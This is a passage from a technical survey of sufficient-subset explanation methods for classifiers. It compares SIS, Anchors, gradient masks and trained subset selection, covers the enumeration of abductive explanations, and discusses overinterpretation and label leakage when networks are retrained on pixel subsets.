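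In their 2025 work on smaller networks, Bassan and colleagues tested one language benchmark, which classifies medical questions for safety. An explanation took 0.71 seconds with the full network and 0.66 seconds with their method, and contained 6.7 features on average. The classifier has few nonlinear neurons, so there was little to gain from shrinking it. The permitted changes apply to the numbers that represent the sentence, so the explanation consists of some of those numbers and does not identify any words. La Malfa and colleagues treated words as features in their verified explanations, but for small fully connected and convolutional networks. Neither result gives a reliable estimate of how long a verified explanation would take for a large language model.

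## Size, sufficiency and speed measured on the same models

Most of the running times above were measured on different networks, so they don't directly compare discrete search with gradient masks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran Anchors, SIS and the gradient mask of Fong and Vedaldi on the same image classifiers: a small fully connected network for MNIST, a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet.

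The comparison covered how much of the input each method kept, how long it took, and how often its subsets passed a robustness test. In this test, the pixels in the subset stay fixed while an adversarial attack changes each of the other pixels by up to ε = 0.12, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A subset passes if the attack fails to change the model's decision.

| Images | Method | Input kept | Time per image | Passed the robust test |
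|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Anchors | 8.98% | 0.11 s | 97.51% |
| MNIST | SIS | 2.35% | 4.34 s | 98.08% |
| MNIST | Gradient mask | 40.36% | 1.13 s | 97.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | Anchors | 20.88% | 0.8 s | 86.47% |
| CIFAR-10 | SIS | 0.87% | 195 s | 84.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient mask | 60.7% | 14.6 s | 92.41% |
| ImageNet | Anchors | 20.29% | 119 s | 88.94% |
| ImageNet | SIS | 0.15% | 262 s | 77.32% |
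| ImageNet | Gradient mask | 78.97% | 267 s | 90.92% |

On ImageNet, SIS and the gradient mask took almost the same time, but SIS kept about 75 pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph and the mask kept about 39,600. The mask's subsets passed the sufficiency test more often, by 13.6 percentage points. Fixing more pixels can only make the attack harder, so it is unclear from the table how much of this gap comes from choosing better pixels and how much from keeping about 500 times as many. A fair test would compare subsets of the same size from both methods, along with a random subset of that size.

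The sizes also depend on settings the paper does not report. A stronger size penalty or a higher cutoff would have made the gradient mask's subsets smaller. The full SIS search would take far longer than 262 seconds on such a photograph, so the researchers must have used a faster version or larger features.

### How hard the robust test is

An attack that finds a counterexample proves that a subset is not robustly sufficient, but an attack that finds none proves nothing. The pass rates are therefore upper limits. This attack was also short: it started each free pixel at a random point in the permitted range and took ten steps of 0.01. A pixel could move by at most 0.1 in a range 0.24 wide, so more than half of the pixels could not reach whichever end would do the most damage. (For CIFAR-10, another table in the paper implies steps of about 0.02, which are still too short to cross the range.)

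Bassan, Eliav and Gur do not report how often the empty subset passes, which is how often the model's decision stays the same when the attack can change every pixel. A pass rate of 77% is hard to interpret without that figure, because if the empty subset also passed 77% of the time, the 75 pixels that SIS kept would have contributed nothing. With an exact test, the empty subset could not pass more often than any other subset, so its pass rate would be at most 97.51% on MNIST, 84.64% on CIFAR-10 and 77.32% on ImageNet.

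The true figures for this attack may be close to those limits. On MNIST, the three methods kept between 2% and 40% of the pixels, but their pass rates differ by less than 0.6 points, which suggests that the choice of subset had little effect. Ordinary image classifiers usually change their decisions under attacks much smaller than 0.12, so a pass rate of 77% with nearly every pixel free to change also suggests that this attack was weak.

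In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues used a verifier and found far fewer subsets from Anchors and SIS to be sufficient, at most a quarter of them. On CIFAR-10, 3% of Anchors subsets and 0% of SIS subsets passed, and on traffic signs 17% and 6% did. The study used much smaller radii, which should have made the test easier. But it also used different networks, and its pass rates are lower limits because a verifier may fail to prove that some sufficient subsets are sufficient. Still, for SIS on CIFAR-10, the attack gives 85% and the verifier gives 0%, and neither figure is a good estimate of the true rate.

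A search without proofs is not always faster than a verified one. In the same experiment, SIS took 323 seconds per MNIST image, longer than the verified search took even on the full network.

### The same subsets under three tests

Because SIS and gradient masks were not designed to resist attacks, Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran two more tests on MNIST, replacing the missing pixels with random values or with black.

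| Method | Input kept | Passed with attack | Passed with random values | Passed with black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| Gradient mask | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |

In the black test, the empty subset should pass for about 10% of digits, because a network gives an all-black image the same class every time and only digits already in that class match. Anchors and the gradient mask did little better. Neither method was designed for a black background, since Anchors selects its features using random replacements, and Fong and Vedaldi usually blurred what they removed.

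The result for SIS is stranger, because SIS selects for baseline sufficiency. If the search and the test use the same baseline and the score threshold τ is above 0.5, every SIS must pass. The paper doesn't explain why 54% failed. The search may have used a different baseline, such as the average image that Carter and colleagues prefer, or a threshold below 0.5, which would let another class score higher. The test may instead have counted images for which SIS returned no subset as failures. Until someone repeats the test with one baseline throughout, the 46.1% pass rate is not good evidence against SIS.

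The other two columns may also conflict. An appendix describes the random values as staying within a limited region around the image, like the attack. If the two regions were the same, a subset that survived every possible change would also survive random ones, so the pass rate under a reliable attack could not be higher than the pass rate under random values. In the table, it is 3 to 7 points higher. Either the random values covered a wider range or the attack missed changes that occurred in the random noise.

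### Training a network to output its own subset

Bassan, Eliav and Gur made this comparison to evaluate their own method, sufficient subset training (SST). For each input, an SST network outputs the usual class scores and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. The subset consists of the features whose number is at least 0.5.

During training, the network processes each input twice. The first pass produces a prediction and a subset. The second pass uses an input that keeps only the subset and replaces everything else. Training minimizes

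L = L_pred + λ L_faith + ξ L_card.

The prediction loss L_pred penalizes a low probability for the correct class on the full input. The faithfulness loss L_faith penalizes a low probability on the masked input for the class the network chose in the first pass. The cardinality loss L_card is the sum of the feature numbers (1.7 in the example) and penalizes larger subsets. The researchers set λ to 1 and tried a range of values for ξ.

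The network learns a different kind of sufficiency depending on whether the replacement in the second pass is a fixed baseline, random values or the result of an attack. The table also covers two language tasks. In IMDB, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and in SNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Data | Replacement in training | Input kept | Passed the matching test | Change in accuracy (points) | Training time, ordinary and SST |
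|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | attack | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 | 5 and 30 min |
| MNIST | random | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 | 5 and 3 min |
| MNIST | black | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 | 5 and 0.4 min |
| CIFAR-10 | attack | 12.99% | 90.43% | −1.96 | 8 and 53 min |
| ImageNet | attack | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 | 21 and 80 h |
| IMDB | random | 49.7% | 95.67% | −0.87 | 1.4 and 6.0 h |
| IMDB | mask token | 28.96% | 98.05% | −0.89 | 1.4 and 2.7 h |
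| SNLI | random | 53.69% | 95.35% | −0.61 | 1.5 and 1.7 h |
| SNLI | mask token | 39% | 95.88% | −0.32 | 1.5 and 2.9 h |

The second pass roughly doubles the computation in each training step, and an attack adds more. But two of the MNIST runs were shorter than ordinary training because they used a higher learning rate and needed fewer passes through the data. After training, the model produces the subset along with its prediction in about a millisecond or less. On ImageNet, SST needed 59 extra hours of training, which is as long as SIS would take to explain about 800 photographs.

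These scores are not directly comparable with the other methods' scores because SST explains a different network. Training against attacks makes a network harder to fool, so a high pass rate may be due to the network rather than the subset. The empty subset's score on the SST network would also help show which is responsible.

It is also unclear how far the training teaches the network to pick the right features. When ξ is close to zero, the subset stays at about 50% of the input, which Bassan, Eliav and Gur attribute to feature numbers that barely move from their random starting values. The faithfulness loss alone therefore seems to have little effect on which features are chosen. The classifier may learn to answer from whatever features it receives. The network could also learn to encode its first answer in the positions of the pixels it keeps, which the faithfulness loss would reward too.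 The paper reports no test for this.

Subsets learned under one replacement rule often fail under another:

| Data | Replacement in training | Passed with attack | Passed with random values | Passed with black or mask token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | attack | 99.28% | 99.32% | 11.82% |
| MNIST | random | 98.85% | 99.11% | 8.16% |
| MNIST | black | 98.91% | 98.38% | 96.52% |
| IMDB | random | – | 95.67% | 77.7% |
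| IMDB | mask token | – | 75.7% | 98.05% |
| SNLI | random | – | 95.35% | 93.12% |
| SNLI | mask token | – | 44.81% | 95.88% |

On MNIST, the subsets learned with attacks contain only about 11 pixels, and those learned with random values only about 5. When all other pixels are black, these subsets do about as well as the empty subset would. They pass the other two tests because small changes leave the digit visible. An experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this explanation. With random changes of up to 0.12, SST kept 9.4% of the image and passed 87.92% of the time. When the random values could cover the whole brightness range, it kept 50.75% and passed only 15.95% of the time.

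### Results on text

For ordinary language models, the comparison covers SIS and two versions of Anchors but no gradient mask. The second version of Anchors replaces words with similar ones. All the models were based on BERT.

| Text | Method | Input kept | Time | Passed with random words | Passed with mask token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Anchors | 1.12% | 22 s | 89.1% | 39.6% |
| IMDB | Anchors, similar words | 1.16% | 20 s | 89.14% | 23.37% |
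| IMDB | SIS | 22.57% | 15 s | 88.97% | 97.89% |
| SNLI | Anchors | 10% | 95 s | 35.24% | 40.24% |
| SNLI | Anchors, similar words | 18% | 161 s | 28.55% | 33.94% |
| SNLI | SIS | 12.74% | 23 s | 44.84% | 49.29% |

When every word is masked, a model gives the same or nearly the same answer to all texts of the same length. The empty subset should therefore pass the mask-token test for about half of the IMDB reviews and a third of the SNLI pairs. Both versions of Anchors pass less often than that on IMDB and about as often on SNLI. Some of their failures may be due to searches running out of time, since Anchors exceeded the ten-minute limit on 20% of the reviews.

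On IMDB, SIS did almost as well as SST on the mask-token test (97.89% against 98.05%) with fewer words and no retraining. On SNLI, it passed only about half the time even though it selects words by this kind of test, and this result is also unexplained.

### Other direct comparisons

Hase and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal sizes by scoring subsets at 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. They also gave each method the same budget, typically 1,000 forward and backward passes through a BERT model. Their gradient search, adapted from Fong and Vedaldi's method, adjusts one weight per word, but at each step it draws a yes-or-no mask from the weights, so the model never receives a half-removed word.

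They compared it with Anchors, a random search that tries random subsets and keeps the best, and a local search of their own. The local search starts from ten random subsets and repeatedly swaps a kept word for a removed one, accepting the swap if the score improves. The table gives the average loss of confidence compared with the full text, in percentage points. Lower is better, and a negative number means the model was more confident with the subset.

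| Task | Gradient search | Anchors | Random search | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17.6 | 11.9 | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| BoolQ | 5.1 | 12.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Evidence Inference | −10.6 | 7.1 | −17.1 | −20.8 |
| FEVER | 0.7 | 6.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| MultiRC | −0.1 | 5.4 | −7.4 | −10.2 |

Random search beat gradient search on all five tasks, and again on models trained with masked texts. This is the clearest evidence against gradient search on text, though the gradient search was set to find subsets of 5%, while the score also covered larger ones. A thousand tries also cover a much larger share of the possible word subsets in a short text than of the possible pixel subsets in a photograph. The study did not include SIS.

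*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides each photograph into 49 patches and looks for the fewest that keep at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence. Its beam search adds one patch at a time and keeps the best 3 or 15 combinations at each step. On the ImageNet validation photographs, with the classifier VGG, the search found a sufficient subset of at most ten patches for about 80% of images, compared with about 50% for I-GOS, a gradient-optimized mask. Both methods had the same size limit, but the beam search tests its combinations directly against the 90% target, and it relies on an importance map from another method to choose which patches to try. The coarse grid also removes fine detail that a gradient mask can use.

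Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) included a random ranking in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, which the comparison by Bassan, Eliav and Gur lacks. They fixed the top-ranked pixels, used an attack to estimate the smallest change to the other pixels that would alter the decision, and combined the results over many subset sizes. Their greedy search builds the subset by adding the pixels with the largest estimated increase in that smallest change. It scored 98.0 on MNIST, compared with 78.6 for Fong and Vedaldi's mask and 64.4 for a random ranking. On ImageNet, the scores were 31.6, 21.6 and 18.0, respectively.

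The greedy search had an advantage because it optimized the measure used to judge it. Hsieh and colleagues therefore added a test that neither method had optimized for, in which they restored pixels in ranked order over a background of random values and measured the model's score. The greedy search again scored higher than the gradient mask, 270.8 to 109.0 on MNIST and 183.7 to 136.0 on ImageNet. A random ranking scored 51.7 on MNIST and 31.7 on ImageNet, so on ImageNet the gradient mask achieved about two thirds of the greedy search's improvement over the random ranking.

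## What to do when many subsets are equally valid

The comparisons above scored one subset per method for each input, but an input can have a huge number of valid subsets. Take a majority vote of 21 binary features, which outputs 1 when at least 11 of them equal 1, and let all 21 equal 1. Fixing any 11 features guarantees the output. Fixing only ten does not, because the other 11 could all be 0. Every group of 11 features is therefore an abductive explanation, and there are

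C(21, 11) = 352,716

of them. They are all the same size, so each is also a minimum.

With a baseline of 0, SIS reports only one sufficient subset. BackSelect can remove 10 features without changing the output, and FindSIS then restores 11. The search stops there because the remaining 10 do not form a majority. The tie-breaking rule alone determines which 11 features SIS reports.

A classifier with n binary features can have at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) subset-minimal explanations for one input, which is 352,716 when n is 21. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, derive this limit from Sperner's theorem, which applies because no subset-minimal explanation contains another. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, counted 482,185,073,664 abductive explanations for a trained decision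 tree's answer on one handwritten digit, and some of them differed in many pixels.

### How a search settles on one answer

A simpler version of the four-feature classifier outputs 1 when

(x1 and x2) or x4.

For the input 1111, the abductive explanations are {4} and {1,2}. A deletion search returns {1,2} if it tries removing feature 4 before it tries 1 or 2, and {4} otherwise. Two thirds of the orders give {4}.

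The first feature the search tries to remove stays in the answer only if every abductive explanation contains it. Whoever chooses the order can use this to hide a feature. Suppose x1 and x2 stand for a good income and no debts, and x4 for living in a favoured district. A lender that tries removing x4 first can truthfully report that the applicant's income and lack of debts were enough for the loan, without mentioning the district.

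Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good traversal order requires knowing which features matter, but the explanation is supposed to identify those features. Their method, *FAME*, needs no traversal order but still returns only one of the valid subsets.

In SIS, the way ties are broken can change which subsets the search finds, just as the traversal order can. On the full four-feature classifier, features 3 and 4 tie for first removal. Removing feature 3 first led to the collection {4}, {1,2}, while removing feature 4 first gives only {1,2}. The search then stops before finding {4} because the model is not monotone, and features 3 and 4 together are not sufficient even though feature 4 alone is.

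Even for a monotone model, the collection leaves out sufficient subsets that overlap with the ones it contains. A classifier that outputs 1 when x1 and (x2 or x3) has two explanations for the input 111, {1,2} and {1,3}. SIS reports one of them and stops, because nothing is sufficient once it has masked feature 1. A list with one entry therefore does not show that the input has only one sufficient subset. Carter and colleagues chose non-overlapping subsets to limit the computation and to keep the list short enough to read, since an input with n features can have at most n of them.

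### Listing every abductive explanation

Under the robust rule, a search can in principle find all the minimal sufficient subsets. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) do this in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* by also looking for contrastive explanations, which are subset-minimal sets of features that can change the decision while all the others keep their observed values. For (x1 and x2) or x4 and the input 1111, the contrastive explanations are {1,4} and {2,4}, because the output becomes 0 only if feature 4 changes along with feature 1 or feature 2.

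Every robustly sufficient subset contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and the exact search for a minimum relies on this fact. A set with this property is called a hitting set, and the abductive explanations are the subset-minimal hitting sets. Here, the contrastive explanations are {1,4} and {2,4}, and their minimal hitting sets are {4} and {1,2}. The relationship also holds in reverse, so the minimal hitting sets of the abductive explanations {4} and {1,2} are {1,4} and {2,4}.

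The search uses this duality to build both lists at once. Like the exact search for a minimum, it sends the verifier a smallest hitting set of the groups found so far. But it continues after the first proof and skips any set that contains an abductive explanation already on the list. When the verifier returns a counterexample, the search restores as many of the changed features as it can while keeping the decision changed. The features that remain changed form a new contrastive explanation.

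| Step | Proposed set | Verifier's answer | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | counterexample | contrastive {2,4} |
| 2 | {2} | counterexample | contrastive {1,4} |
| 3 | {4} | proved | abductive {4} |
| 4 | {1,2} | proved | abductive {1,2} |

Every other set that hits both contrastive explanations contains {4} or {1,2}, so the list is complete.

Ignatiev and colleagues used this search to list every abductive explanation for every row of six tables. The models were collections of small decision trees, 50 per class.

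| Data | Rows | Abductive explanations per row | Contrastive explanations per row | Average time per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 1.4 s |
| Lending | 4,414 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.1 s |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 16.4 | 21.1 | 1.0 s |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 0.1 s |
| German (credit) | 1,000 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 16.9 s |
| Spambase (email) | 2,344 | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.9 s |

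Each row of the German credit data took 748 solver queries on average, and the slowest row took 193 seconds, so a full list is practical for models of this size. But the spam data had to be reduced to ten words per email to make the search fast enough, and a query on a large neural network takes far longer.

The list can also be too long. Suppose a classifier has 40 features in 20 pairs and outputs 1 when at least one feature in every pair equals 1. If all 40 equal 1, the contrastive explanations are the 20 pairs. An abductive explanation takes one feature from each pair, so there are 2^20, or about a million. If the classifier instead outputs 1 when both features in at least one pair equal 1, there are only 20 abductive explanations but about a million contrastive ones. The search finds both kinds, so it can be slow even when the list of abductive explanations is short. *A Formal Framework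 for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) notes this exponential growth for automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, but recommends finding all the abductive explanations to avoid bias.

The duality requires a monotone sufficiency rule, so this search cannot list every subset that is sufficient under a baseline.

### What the explanations have in common

Some facts about the full set of abductive explanations can be found without listing them all. A feature belongs to every abductive explanation exactly when changing that feature alone can change the decision, a fact Bassan and Katz used for their lower bound. Each such feature is a contrastive explanation by itself, and a verifier can find them all with one query per feature. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that a feature belongs to at least one abductive explanation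 exactly when it belongs to at least one contrastive explanation.

Audemard and colleagues call a feature necessary if it appears in every explanation and relevant if it appears in at least one. They prove that both groups can be computed quickly for a decision tree, even when listing every explanation is infeasible. In their example, a tree identifies a type of orchid from four features, which are fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth. A plant with all four has two explanations. One consists of fragrant flowers and sympodial growth, and the other of one or two leaves, large flowers, and sympodial growth. All four features are therefore relevant, but only sympodial growth is necessary.

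Ignatiev and colleagues show how useful the necessary features can be. They trained a collection of decision trees to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For a real 6, many of the pixels that could each change the decision on their own lay near the edge of the image. The generator sometimes left grey pixels there, which real digits seldom have, and the classifier had learned to use this difference. The researchers found this without listing any abductive explanations.

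For the majority vote, no feature is necessary and all 21 are relevant. Audemard and colleagues also calculate the share of explanations that contain each feature, which here is 11/21 for every feature. This shows that the features matter equally and that no single one is required for the decision. A single explanation would wrongly suggest that only 11 of the features matter.

Another response is to state a criterion and report the explanation that best meets it. Choosing the shortest does not help with the majority vote or the 20 pairs, where all explanations are the same size. Audemard and colleagues also prove that even a decision tree can have exponentially many shortest explanations. ReX gives priority to the pixels with the highest causal responsibility, but Kelly and colleagues do not claim that the subset it reports contains all the information relevant to a decision.

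### Finding several subsets in one photograph

For photographs, researchers usually look for a few clearly different subsets. Shitole and colleagues reported conflicting counts from their patch search. One table lists an average of 1.87 non-overlapping subsets per photograph, with two the most common number, but in another table 79% of photographs had only one. When two subsets could share one patch, about 31% of photographs in the second table had between two and five. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a follow-up on 5,000 photographs, reports that about 30% had more than one, which supports the second table.

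Chockler and colleagues extended ReX into MultEX, which first computes the usual responsibility map, then places a circular window at random and shows the classifier only the pixels inside. If the classifier does not return its original class, MultEX widens the window, and if that fails, it moves the window towards an area of higher responsibility. Once a window works, MultEX selects pixels inside it in order of responsibility until they are sufficient. It repeats this from other starting points, ten times by default, and keeps the largest group of subsets that do not overlap too much. This takes about 15 seconds per image.

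They ran MultEX on about 3,900 ImageNet photographs and allowed no overlap. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Classifier | More than one subset, at any confidence | More than one subset, with at least 90% of the original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 91.5% | 47.7% |
| ConvNext Large | 97.8% | 12.7% |
| ViT-B/32 | 31.4% | 5.4% |

These percentages are lower bounds because the search makes only a few attempts and looks for compact regions. They also depend heavily on the required confidence. With ConvNext, nearly every photograph has several regions that each produce the right label, but few have several that each produce it with almost full confidence.

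A single explanation can miss a problem with the model. ResNet50 labels a picture of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three sufficient subsets for that label. Two included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. The third was part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. Someone who saw only one of the first two would have had no reason to suspect that part of the shorts was also enough for the label.

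Shitole and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing several explanations. They showed 60 students a photograph and two copies of it with different parts covered, and asked which copy the classifier would assign to the original class with more confidence. Students given a diagram built from up to three sufficient subsets averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10. Students given a single importance map averaged 5.4 or 5.3, about what guessing would give.

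The diagram also showed how confidence fell as patches were removed, and students could click on an answer to highlight the related parts. In a further test with 40 students, scores fell significantly when the researchers either removed the clicking or showed only the sufficient subsets, so the improvement did not come only from seeing more than one subset.

### One gradient mask per run

A gradient search has the same problem, because each run returns one mask. On the four-feature classifier, descent ended at {1,2} from one start and at {4} from another. Changing the allowed area or the penalties can also change the mask.

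A mask can also blend many valid subsets. For the majority vote, suppose the score rises with the sum of the weights, and the optimizer minimizes the total weight needed to score as high as 11 kept features. If all the weights start equal, they all end at 11/21, or about 0.52. Each feature appears in the same share of the abductive explanations, so the mask equals the average of all 352,716 of them. Selecting the features with weights above 0.5 would keep all 21.

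Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, used 1,735 ImageNet photographs to measure how much Fong and Vedaldi's masks change with the random start, the strength of the blur, or the number of steps. For ordinary classifiers, changing any of these altered the masks considerably. Masks for classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks were more stable, and the search settled within about ten steps instead of the usual 300. Fong and Vedaldi's own procedure always starts from a circular mask, which Bansal and colleagues say strongly biases the result. Repeated runs from that start may therefore agree even if the image has other good masks.

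Different random starts changed individual masks but had little effect on the average accuracy across photographs. One accuracy measure restores pixels in the mask's order and tracks the classifier's score. Its average varied 74 times as much with the number of steps as with the random start. Many photographs having several masks of similar quality would explain these results. But the results are only indirect evidence about sufficient subsets, because these masks were designed to destroy the prediction rather than preserve it.

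### A defect or a fact about the model

Bansal et al. argue that an explanation should not depend on arbitrary settings, because a doctor or judge could not trust one that changes with a random seed. Shitole et al. and Chockler et al. hold that multiple explanations reflect the classifier itself, which can often recognise an object in more than one way.

The model, the input, the features and the sufficiency rule together determine which subsets are valid, so it is not an error for a search to return different valid subsets on different runs. It is a defect if a mask changes because the search stopped too early. When two runs give different masks, a researcher can convert each mask to a subset and test whether it is sufficient and contains no unnecessary features. If both subsets pass, the difference comes from the model.

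However, the number of explanations is a poor measure of how many ways a model can reach its decision, because it depends on what counts as a feature. If the majority vote's 21 features are grouped into seven blocks of three, a sufficient subset needs four blocks, and the number of explanations falls from 352,716 to 35, even though the vote is unchanged. Many of the 482 billion explanations for one digit probably differ from each other by only a few swapped pixels.

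A single sufficient subset is still good evidence that its features are enough. It is not evidence that the other features played no part, though a reader may well infer this. In the loan example, {1,2} is a correct explanation that leaves out the district. The contrastive explanations {1,4} and {2,4} both include the district, which shows that it can affect the decision.

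## Whether tiny subsets reveal the model or the masking

A sufficient subset can consist of pixels that mean nothing to a person. Carter and colleagues found that image classifiers gave confident answers on a few dozen scattered pixels. They call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image with no recognisable content. Unlike overfitting, overinterpretation may not lower accuracy on test images, because the meaningless pattern can occur in those images too. One of their examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in photographs when dermatologists already suspected cancer.

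### Accuracy on 5% of the pixels

Most of the study uses CIFAR-10. With a threshold of 0.99, the average SIS ranged from only 22 to 26 pixels across three networks, out of 1,024 in each photograph. Carter and colleagues then fixed the subset size at 5% of the pixels (51). In every training and test image, they kept the pixels that backward selection removed last and set the rest to the average value.

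The networks classified these images almost as accurately as whole ones. ResNet20 got 92.48% right, compared with 92.52% on whole images, and its average confidence in its predictions rose by 3.5 percentage points. It did no better than guessing with a random 5% of the pixels. Four people who classified 100 of the chosen subsets got 19.2% right on average, where guessing would give 10%. They got 40.0% right with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. People get about 94% right on whole images.

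This contrast arises partly because the search chose pixels to preserve each network's own prediction, so that network's accuracy was bound to stay near its original level. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own subsets correctly, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of those subsets correctly. ResNet20 and VGG16 scored 29.2% and 27.5% on the same subsets. These last three networks all recognise whole photographs well, but on the subsets they did only a little better than people had.

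Confidence also rises because an explanation built for the predicted class can leave out the evidence against it. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that such an explanation can make the class look more likely than the full input does. In their example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain". The model might predict a 55% chance of readmission from the full note, and 80% from the note without "denies".

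### New networks trained on the subsets

Carter and colleagues next trained networks from scratch on the 5% subsets of the training images and tested them on the 5% subsets of the test images. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Whole images | New network, chosen 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 50.25% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.96% | 51.27% |
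| VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.60% | 53.66% |

They conclude that the chosen pixels carry real statistical signals. The pixels are unaltered, unlike those in an adversarial example, and what a new network learns from them in training images also works on test images. On this reading, the problem lies in the dataset as well as the network, because training only for accuracy does not penalize a network for using such signals. A network trained to resist adversarial attacks had similar subsets.

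The ImageNet results are weaker. A new Inception v3 trained on a chosen 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole photographs and 64.5% for a new network trained on a random 10%. The random pixels gave better results when the right class only had to be among the network's top five guesses (85.4% against 83.7%). The chosen pixels favour one class, so they may contain less information about the alternatives.

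The random subsets are the cleanest evidence that sparse pixels are informative, since the class had no influence on which pixels were chosen. But they don't demonstrate overinterpretation, because a person might recognise the object from them too, which the study did not test. A random 10% of a 299 by 299 photograph is about 8,900 pixels spread evenly over the picture, roughly as many as in a 94 by 94 image.

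The pixels that were enough to give Inception v3 90% confidence made up about 9% of a photograph on average and clustered near the borders. For a pizza, they lay mostly on the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, in the sky. Carter and colleagues infer that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. However, the search method affects where the pixels lie. On CIFAR-10, Batched Gradient SIS, the faster search used for ImageNet, also favoured the edges, while the original search produced a different pattern. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge, but moved towards the centre when the researchers broke ties at random. Every subset passed the sufficiency test, so pixels near the border are enough, but pixels in the centre may be enough too.

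### The search may pass on the answer

A more basic objection is that the new networks may not need any evidence from the photographs. The search chose each image's pixels using the original network's prediction, which was right more than 92% of the time. If the choice of pixels reveals that prediction, a new network can learn to recover it from the choice alone. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true one to avoid adding information about the true class for misclassified images, but this does not stop the prediction itself from leaking.

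In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied L2X, a method that trains one network to select pixels and a second to classify the digit from them. With a single pixel per image, the second network classified 96.0% of handwritten digits correctly. The first network was classifying the digit itself and encoding the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues then trained an independent classifier on images with random pixels hidden, a test they call EVAL-X. That classifier got 11.4% right from the same single pixels, which is about chance.

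Selecting before classifying does not prevent this, because L2X also selects first. The same caution therefore applies to *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026), which generates its masks before the classifier runs. The paper warns that its masks show what was enough for the prediction but do not fully describe how the model reached it.

Backward selection, unlike L2X, is not trained to send a signal, but the positions of the selected pixels can still reveal the class by accident. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, computed importance maps for CIFAR-10 images and marked the most important pixels in each. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the marks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on full images. They also found that a small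 network could tell almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced by a fixed value, so a network that receives a masked image can easily recover the positions. These masks came from gradient-based importance scores, so the 80% figure does not apply directly to SIS.

The choice of which pixel values to keep can also leak the class. Suppose every image is a random scatter of black and white pixels, and a coin toss labels it "cat" or "dog". A search with access to the labels could keep 51 black pixels from each cat and 51 white ones from each dog, and turn the rest grey. A new network trained on these subsets would then be right every time, although the full images are unrelated to the labels. Training on positions alone would not reveal this leak, because the kept pixels could lie anywhere.

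Some results in the supplement to the overinterpretation study are relevant to the objection, although it includes no test with positions alone. In one experiment, new networks learned from pixels selected using a different architecture. The table combines those results with the ones above.

| Pixels chosen by | Its own accuracy on them | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
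| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the signals are valid for any architecture. The pattern also fits the objection, because accuracy depends mainly on which network chose the pixels and hardly at all on which one learned from them. A new ResNet20 scored 94.88% on 51 pixels chosen by ResNet18, more than the 92.52% that ResNet20 reaches on full images. The choice of pixels evidently reflects some of what the better network computed from the full image.

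Randomly cropping and flipping the training subsets should disrupt any code based on exact positions, but accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 1.4 points, which is evidence against such a code. The relative arrangement of the pixels could still have carried one. However, the networks trained this way classified only 11% to 14% of whole photographs correctly, close to guessing, while networks trained on random subsets with the same cropping and flipping classified 21% to 37% correctly. Whole photographs were unfamiliar to both groups, so the networks trained on chosen pixels seem to have learned less about the photographs themselves.

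### Subsets for any class

If the search can find pixels for any class, a subset reveals little about why the network chose the class it did. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) tested this with a vision transformer, four random ImageNet photographs and five random classes. For all 20 combinations, the gradient-based search found a subset of the photograph's pixels that the transformer assigned to the random class with more than 90% confidence. The paper therefore compares SIS to an adversarial attack that deletes pixels.

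The sample is tiny, and SIS as originally defined applies only to a class that already reaches the threshold on the full input. Still, this is good evidence that a confident answer on a few pixels need not reflect the original decision. It does not affect the retraining result, but it suggests how to test that result.

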